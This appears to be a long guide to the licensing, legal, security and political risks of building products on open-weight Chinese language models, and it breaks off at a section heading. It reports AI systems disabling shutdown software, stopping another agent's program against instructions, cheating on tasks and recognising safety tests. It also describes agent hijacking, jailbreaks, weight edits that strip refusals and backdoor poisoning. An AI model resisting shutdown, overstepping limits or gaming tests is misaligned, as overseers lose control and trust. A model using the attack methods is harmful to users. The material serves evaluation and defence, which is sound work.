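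Kimi K2.5's licence has the attribution rule for products that earn over $20 million a month. In late 2025 Cursor announced annual revenue of over $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month, so on a plain reading its editor should have displayed the model's name. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor used K2.5 through the American host Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". That settled the matter, because only Moonshot could have enforced the clause. A smaller company without such a partnership shouldn't expect the same treatment.

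Cursor's customers faced little data risk from this, because the model ran on an American host's servers. But a customer that had promised its own clients not to use Chinese models would have broken that promise without knowing. Cognition, another American company, said in October 2025 that it had trained SWE-1.5, a coding model for its Windsurf editor, from a leading open-source base model it didn't name. Developers suspected the base was Z.ai's GLM.

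Each model family splits text into tokens in its own way, so the number of tokens a supplier bills for an unusual text can point to the base model. Model names sometimes appear in error messages too. A contract that names the base model, version and licence, and requires the supplier to give notice before changing them, is more reliable.

If Cursor offers Composer in the EU, it probably has to publish its own summary of the data it added. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. By Robinson's figure, Cursor's own training took three times as much compute as training the base model.

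### Legal exposure from the training data

If a lab trained its model on pirated books, or on answers it took from Claude, a company that only uses the model might have to pay, depending on the type of claim. The company will bear any such cost itself, because the open licences offer no indemnity (a promise to cover a customer's losses if someone else sues). The MIT licence provides the software "as is". Moonshot and MiniMax expressly refuse to guarantee that their models infringe nobody's rights, and Moonshot extends the refusal to the model's output. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend paying business customers against copyright claims, subject to conditions.

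The licence for MiniMax's H3 video model goes further in the lab's favour. It requires users of the weights to indemnify MiniMax, whereas MiniMax indemnifies users of its API, according to Atlas Cloud, which sells hosted access to models and so benefits from the comparison. The H3 licence also excludes the US, the EU, Britain and South Korea, though organisations there can apply individually for permission. MiniMax's Ryan Lee attributed the American exclusion to Hollywood studios' copyright suit against the company, according to 周.

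#### Terms of service

American labs forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing one. If a Chinese lab broke those terms, as Anthropic and OpenAI allege, it broke its own contract. A contract normally binds only the parties to it, and a company that just downloads the resulting model is not a party. But if the company is also a Claude customer and fine-tunes Kimi on Claude's answers to build a rival product, it breaches its own agreement with Anthropic.

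#### Trade secrets

US trade secret law can apply to people who signed no contract, if they use a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means such as deception. An ordinary answer from Claude isn't secret, because Anthropic sells it to the public. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because American labs take steps to conceal it. A large collection of ordinary answers might also qualify. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes could be trade secret theft, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

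A plaintiff would still have to show that the weights contain a particular secret and that the downstream company had reason to know. The security agencies' advisory of September 2026, which named six Chinese labs, makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know. Showing that the secret is in the weights is much more difficult than showing the company had reason to know, because nobody can recover Claude's reasoning traces from Kimi's parameters. No court appears to have decided whether distillation is trade secret theft, let alone whether a user of the distilled model is liable. The risk seems small for a company that only uses such a model, and larger for one that resells it and has enough money to be worth suing.

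#### Copyright

Copyright is a weak basis for a claim over distillation because US law protects only works with a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Authors, artists and publishers whose work went into the training data have a much stronger basis for a copyright claim.

American trial judges have so far looked mainly at the labs. In June 2025, the judge in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled. In the same week as that ruling, another judge ruled for Meta, partly because the authors suing Meta had brought too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Whether training is lawful therefore depends on where the lab got its copies, which Chinese labs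 don't disclose.

A self-hosting company also has to ask whether the model's weights contain copies of copyrighted training material, and European courts disagree on this. In November 2025, England's High Court ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image model wasn't an infringing copy, because it didn't store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this memorisation was a reproduction. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a company that installs a model on a server in Germany may be making an unauthorised copy of whatever the model has memorised. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither involved a company that had only downloaded someone else's model.

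The most likely legal claim against a company that builds on a model is over what its product shows users. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI website liable for pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman, even though the operator got its image generator from another company through an API. The damages were only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). This risk exists with any model, and filters that block long quotations and famous characters reduce it. American labs have an advantage here because they will pay part of the cost of such claims.

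#### Personal data

Regulators have gone further towards making users responsible for how a model was trained. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a company deploying someone else's model should assess whether the developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. The assessment should be more thorough when the risk is higher, and it is harder to pass if a regulator has ruled against the developer. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, to delete models they built from improperly obtained data, but such an order binds the company that did the training. A company that could switch to another model within a week has much less to lose from any of these claims.

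### Checking the files step by step

Even when the licence and legal risk are acceptable, the company has to make sure that its files are the ones the lab released and that they are safe to load.

1. Find the official repository by following the link from the lab's own website. Searching by model name isn't enough, because anyone can republish a model. The Hugging Face user Rab007, in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, for example, offers a copy with Alibaba's description attached. The visible difference is the account name, "Rab007" instead of "Qwen". The copy may be perfectly good, but nothing on it vouches for that. Account names can also change hands. In 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that attackers could register the names of deleted accounts and serve their own files to software that still pointed there.

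2. Pin the version. Each change to a Hugging Face repository has an identifier called a commit hash. Software that requests the latest version may get different files next month, while software that requests a particular commit always gets the same ones.

3. Compare hashes. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file, a 64-character fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. The company calculates the hash of its own download and compares the two. A match shows that the download is intact. It doesn't show that the file is genuine, because an attacker who took over the lab's account could replace the file and the hash together. Alibaba publishes its weights on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, its Chinese equivalent, so comparing the hashes on the two sites is a better check.

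4. Check the signature, if there is one. The lab signs with a private key and the user verifies with the matching public key, so an attacker would have to steal the key as well as the account. Tools for signing models have existed since 2025, but many labs still don't use them.

5. Accept only safe formats. Older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when the file opens. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code, including one that gave the attacker control of the victim's machine. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all use it for their current flagships.

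6. Read any code that comes with the weights. The instructions for Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 in Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, include the setting `trust_remote_code=True`. This tells the library to download Python files from the repository and run them, so safetensors alone doesn't protect the user. Qwen3.8's instructions don't need it, because the library already supports the model. A company can have an engineer review the files and pin them to the reviewed commit. It can also use a serving program with its own implementation of the model.

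7. Load the model for the first time on an isolated machine with no passwords, no customer data and no internet connection. Then copy the approved files to the company's own storage and install from there.

For a model the size of K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, the checks take an engineer perhaps a day or two. They show that the files came from the lab and that loading them runs no hostile code. They can't detect unwanted behaviour that the lab, or someone who modified the model, trained into the weights.

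### Compressed copies and one name for several models

Most companies run a quantised copy of the model that the lab trained, with each weight stored in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 700 billion parameters, such as GLM-5.2, takes about 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8. Rounding the weights changes the model's answers slightly, and stronger compression changes them more. Moonshot ships K3 already compressed to about 4.5 bits per weight (1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters).

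When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it ran an 8-bit copy on its own servers instead of the 16-bit original, because an OpenRouter listing suggested that Z.ai serves the 8-bit version to customers. CAISI's check against Z.ai's published scores rules out gross errors. But the check used GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition, and strong models already score near the maximum on tests like these, so a slight loss of ability would barely show. Long agent jobs are more sensitive to such a loss, because a small early error can spoil everything after it.

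CAISI also warned that Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A lab can run filters on its own servers that don't come with the downloaded model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without filters, as a company hosting the model itself would run it unless it added its own. CAISI's findings on how often the model refuses dangerous requests therefore apply to the downloaded weights, and customers of Z.ai's API can't rely on them.

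Alibaba discloses a similar difference between its downloadable and hosted models. The downloadable Qwen3.8 handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba calls the official version, also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and comes with built-in tools. Yet the scores on the download's model card are labelled Qwen3.8-Max. A company that chose the model for its scores, or tried it through the API, would have to test the downloaded version itself.

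A model may pass through several other developers between the lab and the user. Alibaba counts over 300,000 derivatives of Qwen models, according to eWEEK. In a typical chain, one developer fine-tunes the lab's weights for legal work, another compresses the result and a third uploads it under a new name. Hugging Face shows these relationships in a "model tree", but it relies on what uploaders declare. The licence label is equally unreliable, because an uploader can't grant rights that the lab kept. MiniMax's terms explicitly cover fine-tuned versions of M3, so they still apply to one labelled "Apache 2.0".

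Even a reputable intermediary can make the terms harder to follow. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), a 4-bit version of Alibaba's largest open model, is covered by NVIDIA's own agreement, and NVIDIA describes it as ready for commercial use. But Alibaba's licence requires large model services to get separate permission. NVIDIA may have arranged something with Alibaba, but a cloud company with $60 million in revenue should ask both companies whether it needs Alibaba's permission before selling access to the model.

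Derivatives can also differ from the original in more than their weights. Each model comes with a chat template, a small file that wraps every user message in the format the model expects. Whoever repackages the model can edit this file, and an added line could put a hidden instruction into every conversation. A careful company compares the template with the lab's original. It also records the commit, the hashes, the number of bits per weight and the serving software for the exact copy it tested, and repeats its tests when any of them changes.

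## Security, censorship and hidden behaviour

A company can have a genuine model file under a suitable licence and still not know how the model will behave. Outsiders may manipulate it into following their instructions, users may get it to help with a crime, and it may repeat the Chinese government's positions. It may also cause harm only in circumstances nobody thought to test. A developer can check for manipulation, misuse and political slant with a few hundred prompts each, but no amount of testing can rule out hidden behaviour.

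### Agent hijacking

In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. Suppose the Lyon shop lets its assistant read customers' emails, look up orders and send replies. An attacker writes to ask about a parcel and adds a paragraph telling the assistant to send the last 50 customers' addresses to another account. The model receives the shop's instructions and the attacker's as one stream of tokens. Labs train models to ignore instructions that arrive inside an email or document, but models sometimes follow them anyway.

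DeepSeek's early models did badly on security when CAISI tested three of them in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, but the American average can't have been above about 8%, since 12 times anything higher would exceed 100%.

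Chinese models had become better at resisting hijacking by July 2026. In CAISI's private test, HijackEval, none of 31 attacks collected from public sources ever hijacked Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The test puts an agent in a simulated office and hides attacks in invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the attack that worked best, then measured that attack on fresh scenarios.

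That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Z.ai can train its model to resist the same public attacks. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. This ranking is tentative because the test covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack. CAISI also tested the American models with the filters their makers include, and the Chinese models without any. That is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between self-hosting and an American API, but it doesn't show whose training is better at making models resist attacks.

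American models can look safe against known attacks and then fail against new ones. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time, while its testers' strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

Open weights make this kind of tailoring easier. An attacker can practise on a private copy indefinitely, without a lab noticing and closing their account. They can also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text would make the model more likely to obey. This applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to GLM-5.2.

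A developer can start with AgentDojo, a free test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich, but should also write attacks against its own tools. It also has to run enough of them. If each malicious message works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n messages works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each malicious message independently has a 1% chance of hijacking the model, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. A developer who runs n tests and sees no hijacking can be 95% confident only that the hijacking rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 clean runs to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%.

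Testing can't make successful hijacking negligibly rare, so it makes more sense for a shop to limit the damage. An assistant that can look up only the orders of the customer who wrote in can't leak anyone else's address, whatever instructions an email contains. Adding a defence around the model is less dependable. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

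### Misuse and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights, not through DeepSeek's API, so the 94% applies to a company that hosts the model itself.

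Open weights alone probably don't explain the difference. The four American models in CAISI's evaluation included gpt-oss, which anyone can download. If the 8% is a plain average of all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. A lab can evidently publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse such requests, and in 2025 DeepSeek had done much less of this training than OpenAI.

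The results for newer Chinese models are mixed:

| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 tasks building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, as an agent | Never refused |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models, less than other Chinese ones |
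| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Building attacks and breaking into a simulated company network | Safeguards didn't stop it |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, of Anthropic | Simple techniques for getting round safeguards | Worked 64% to 100% of the time |

GLM-5.2 refuses when someone states a criminal purpose, but it will write the same attack if the request is framed as a technical exercise. Public jailbreaks hardly helped with openly malicious requests, and often made the model's answers less detailed. A developer who tested only openly malicious requests would wrongly conclude that GLM-5.2 was well protected.

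Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its safeguarded Claude models resisted every attack that worked on GLM-5.3. American companies' safeguards go beyond training models to refuse. They also include separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and the companies can ban accounts. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai described similar safeguards when it announced GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training comes with the weights.

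Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. In abliteration, a user compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI therefore treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse these models.

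This endangers the public more than the company building on the model. The committees cite public reports that attackers used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. A bank faces that threat whichever model it uses. The company's own concern is whether customers can get its product to do something harmful or embarrassing.

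A company can reduce that risk by adding its own filter. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company running GLM-5.2 has to provide its own access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI all publish free models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. If one of them caught 90% of harmful exchanges, it would cut R1-0528's 94% to about 9%, close to the American figure. The real reduction would be smaller, because a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards will sometimes get past the filter too.

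Filters also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated its breach, American models refused to help, and it used GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to show a model the intruder's code and ask what it does, so their requests look much like an intruder's. GLM-5.2 was useful because it responds to requests involving attacks, which counts against it in CAISI's tests. This is only one case, but a security company should take it seriously when choosing a model.

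To repeat these tests, a developer needs one set of harmful requests that fit the product, which it can supplement from public collections such as HarmBench, and one set of legitimate requests that sound alarming. It should try each harmful request plainly, with several public jailbreaks, and as a multi-step task without stating its purpose. It should then record how much useful detail the model gave, since a model can agree to help and produce nothing of value. The developer should run all the tests on the complete product, including the filter.

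### Political censorship and slant

Censorship is the one distinctly Chinese risk. Since 2023, China has required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and labs comply through both filters and training. The chat services of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance consistently block sensitive prompts before the model answers, but block its answers less consistently. A company that hosts its own copy of a model avoids those filters but keeps whatever the lab trained into the weights.

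CAISI has measured political bias in the models' weights. Its 2025 evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading narratives as the American models did. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used more questions and reported the average share of the party's talking points that appeared in the model's answers. That share was about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

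On that definition, a model that refuses to answer looks uncensored because it repeats no talking points. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, counted refusals in a study published in February 2026, which put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3%.

The slant also affects questions that have nothing to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank Central European Institute of Asian Studies, tested models with questions about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Sometimes they stopped discussing the country in question entirely.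 The share of answers with significant party framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in another language.

These figures look much worse than CAISI's 7% for Kimi in English, but the two tests measure different things. An answer that repeats two of a possible 20 talking points would score 10% by CAISI's method, while CEIAS might count the whole answer as slanted. CEIAS's measure is more useful to a publisher that wants to know how many of its articles would need correcting.

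Both organisations set out to find Chinese influence, and neither score measures the slants of American models. CAISI's results came with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Even so, the difference between Chinese and American models is too large, and appears in too many independent tests, to be a product of the question lists alone.

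Whether the slant survives depends on how the model is modified. The House committees warn that a model carries its original training and behaviour into every product that companies build from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests otherwise. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It then asked both models 152 questions about China, each paired with a similar question that didn't mention China, and had AI models from four American labs judge the answers. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

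The experiment covers one pair of models and doesn't show why the slant failed to transfer. It also doesn't address the committees' question, because CTGT distilled DeepSeek's answers on other subjects into a separate model, whereas Cursor and most other companies start from the Chinese weights and train them further. A company that fine-tunes Kimi to write better code has no reason to change its political answers, so they will probably stay the same.

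Deliberate retraining can remove censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer the questions it had avoided, and released it as R1 1776. Researchers led by Can Rager later found that the 70-billion-parameter version answered those questions, but that a compressed copy of it again refused some of them in line with party policy. Anyone running a compressed copy of a retrained model should therefore test that copy.

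This hardly matters for the Lyon shop, which answers questions about parcels, but it matters a lot for a news summariser, a school or a travel company that has to describe Taiwan. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, says financial firms worry about how a model would describe the risks in China's property sector.

The paired design is easy to copy. A developer can write 100 or so questions that its users might ask, then a matching version of each about another country. It then asks the model both versions several times in every language the product supports, and counts refusals, omissions and false statements separately. Running an American model on the same questions shows which problems are specific to the Chinese model.

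### Insecure code and political triggers

Political training may also affect a model's work outside politics. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by DeepSeek's R1. It ran the model from its weights, so that filters on DeepSeek's servers could not interfere, and gave it programming tasks with and without politically sensitive details. The code had serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

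One task asked for an app where members of a Uyghur community could meet. R1 wrote a working app with no proper login checks, which left users' data open to anyone. The flaws were less severe when the same request was for a football fan club's website. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning before refusing.

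CrowdStrike's explanation was that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules had attached negative associations to certain words, which then affected its code. It didn't accuse DeepSeek of doing this on purpose. Researchers had seen something similar earlier in 2025, when models they trained to write insecure code also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible but untested, since only DeepSeek knows what it trained R1 on. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software, which gives it an interest in the finding. R1 dates from January 2025, so the figures may not hold for V4.1 or for other labs' models.

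For most companies, the 19% rate of serious flaws in R1's ordinary code matters more than the 27.2%. Reviewing and scanning all generated code deals with both problems, and developers need to do it with American models too, because those also write insecure code.

A developer who works for a human rights group or the Taiwanese government should repeat the test with a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, they would need roughly 400 programs with the sensitive detail and 400 without. A trial with 20 of each would probably miss a rise of that size.

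### Backdoors

CrowdStrike's finding resembles a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Someone can plant one by writing training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour and mixing them with ordinary examples in which the model behaves well. The model then passes normal tests because they don't contain the trigger. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, from January 2024, a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it mainly taught the model to hide it better.

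Planting a backdoor may not take much access. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a rare phrase. This worked on every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data or sabotaging code, and the models were small. Still, a stranger who puts pages on the web might be able to plant a backdoor in an American or a Chinese model without the lab knowing. A lab can do it far more easily, as can anyone who fine-tunes the weights and republishes them.

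Finding a backdoor by trial and error is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying a million a second would take about 32 years. Methods that look inside the model do better. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of its deliberately backdoored models could detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that relies on backdoored models tending to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts the model to leak those examples and searches the leaked text for the trigger. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and less well when the output varies, as with subtly flawed code. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the current Chinese flagships are more than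 100 times larger.

In another experiment, from March 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Companies that download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 get the weights but not the training data, so they are better placed to find a hidden aim than API customers, but worse placed than the teams that succeeded.

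Nobody appears to have publicly shown that a Chinese lab planted a backdoor on purpose. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that there had never been solid evidence for officials' fears of backdoors that send out users' information. The House committees received classified briefings and had good reason to publicise an example, but in the title of their November finding they warned only that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Tests are bad at finding backdoors, so the lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that there are none.

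A lab has less incentive to hide a backdoor in weights it publishes than in a model it runs on its own servers. Thousands of researchers could keep and examine the published weights, and one discovery could ruin the lab's business abroad. On its own servers, the lab could give one customer a different model for an afternoon and leave no trace. A cautious government agency should therefore worry more about a Chinese API than about weights on its own machines. The risk of discovery is a weaker deterrent when the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, such as bad code, because the lab could plausibly deny having planted it.

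A company can still protect itself against a backdoor it can't find. A model can't send data to an unknown server if the company has blocked outgoing connections, and flawed code does no harm if someone catches it before release.

### Unwanted behaviour and models that recognise tests

Models also misbehave without a trigger and without anyone intending it, which is a more immediate problem for companies that use agents. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and found that it repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported on the same tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

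The most detailed results come from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members are from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when it learned that a shutdown was coming, and in 2% when the prompt also explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interfering. Fangcun took no money or free computing from DeepSeek, and a Chinese group has little reason to exaggerate a Chinese model's faults. Its tests went through DeepSeek's API, so a self-hosting company would need to repeat them.

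At least one American model has behaved similarly. In May 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in seven of 100 runs, despite being told to allow the shutdown. The two tests are too different to rank the models, but they suggest that a company should write such permissions into an agent's instructions and also enforce them with controls the agent can't access.

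Fangcun also warned that the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The lab Neo Research had reported in June that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise evaluations, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one scenario, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

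A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does at work, so every result above could be too favourable, for American models as well as Chinese ones. Self-hosting helps a little, because the company can read the model's full reasoning, which American labs now hide, and discard test runs in which the model mentions being tested. The company can also run a new model alongside its existing system for a few weeks. The model receives real emails and proposes actions, which staff check but the software doesn't carry out. Real emails don't look like an evaluation, so the model is less likely to behave well only because it has spotted a test.

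## Government restrictions and the risk of losing the supplier

Even a model that passes every test can become unusable if a government bans it or the lab stops supplying it. As of December 2026, no US federal or EU law imposes a general ban on private companies building on Chinese models. The bans in force apply to governments and the companies that sell to them, and most name only DeepSeek.

### American rules and proposals

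| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026 | The Pentagon and its contractors | DeepSeek, and probably other Chinese AI | Law since December 2025 |
| Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies, and contractors through their contracts | DeepSeek and products built on its models | In force since July 2026 |
| State bans, such as those in Texas, New York and Virginia | State agencies and their staff | DeepSeek on government devices | In force since early 2025 |
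| Entity List | Anyone exporting to a listed company | Z.ai, among the labs discussed here | In force since January 2025 |
| Senate bill S. 765 | Federal agencies | DeepSeek's app | Bill |
| Disclosure plan | Companies such as Airbnb | Any Chinese model | Under discussion |

Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products from their systems, along with third-party products developed using "DeepSeek implementations", under a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order described in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). DHS dated the order 24 July but did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

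Most of the dangers DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own service, such as servers in China and an iPhone app with security flaws, and self-hosting avoids them. The only one that concerns the weights is a warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Yet as worded, the order seems to ban even an American product that runs V4-Pro entirely on American servers.

The order reaches contractors through FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in federal contracts. The clause requires contractors to monitor for such orders, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It also forbids them to supply the banned products or use them in the contract work, and it applies the same rules to subcontractors. A software company with one federal customer therefore has to know which models its suppliers use, though its work for private customers is unaffected. Before March 2026, many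 of Cursor's customers didn't know which models Cursor used.

Section 1532 similarly bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using it on defence work. Published summaries differ on whether the ban covers other Chinese models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe a ban on AI from China in general. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a database entry still awaiting review, limits "covered artificial intelligence" to DeepSeek and High-Flyer and puts other companies in a separate category.

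A contractor should assume the wide reading, since it could lose the contract if it gets this wrong. On that reading, an engineer who writes defence software with Cursor's Composer is breaking the rule, because Cursor built Composer on Kimi. The law firm Freshfields says contractors need to research an AI product's origins and ownership. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research or evaluation.

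Alibaba has an extra problem because the Pentagon calls it and the search company Baidu "Chinese military companies". Both strongly reject the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The label doesn't stop private companies from using Qwen, but it bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with Alibaba and, from June 2027, from buying its products through intermediaries.

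State bans on DeepSeek in Texas, New York and Virginia came within weeks of its rise to fame, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that Virginia's order also covers networks the state owns or maintains. A consultant who opens DeepSeek on their own laptop over a state office's network could therefore break the order.

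### What the Entity List means for a downloader

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The department added Z.ai in January 2025. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, says that listing more labs would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. That is misleading, because the list restricts sending things to a listed company but not receiving things from it.

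Downloading GLM-5.3 is legal in the United States. The Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face openly used it to investigate its own breach. An American company that fine-tunes GLM can publish the result, since published software mostly falls outside the export rules. It would probably need an export licence to send the improved weights privately to Z.ai.

Customers of Z.ai's API face an additional legal risk. American law treats sending unpublished technical information to a foreign company as an export, so an engineer who pastes proprietary source code into a prompt may be exporting it to a company on the Entity List. The API contract is with Z.ai's Singapore company, which complicates the question, and an American customer should take legal advice before sending code.

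A committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October the government had not listed any lab over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

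Treasury sanctions would do much more damage than the Entity List. Americans can't legally pay a company on the Treasury's main sanctions list or have almost any other dealings with it. If Moonshot were on that list, an American host couldn't pay Moonshot its share of the revenue from Kimi K3, and most hosts would probably drop the model at once. None of the main labs appears to be on the list.

### What Washington might do next

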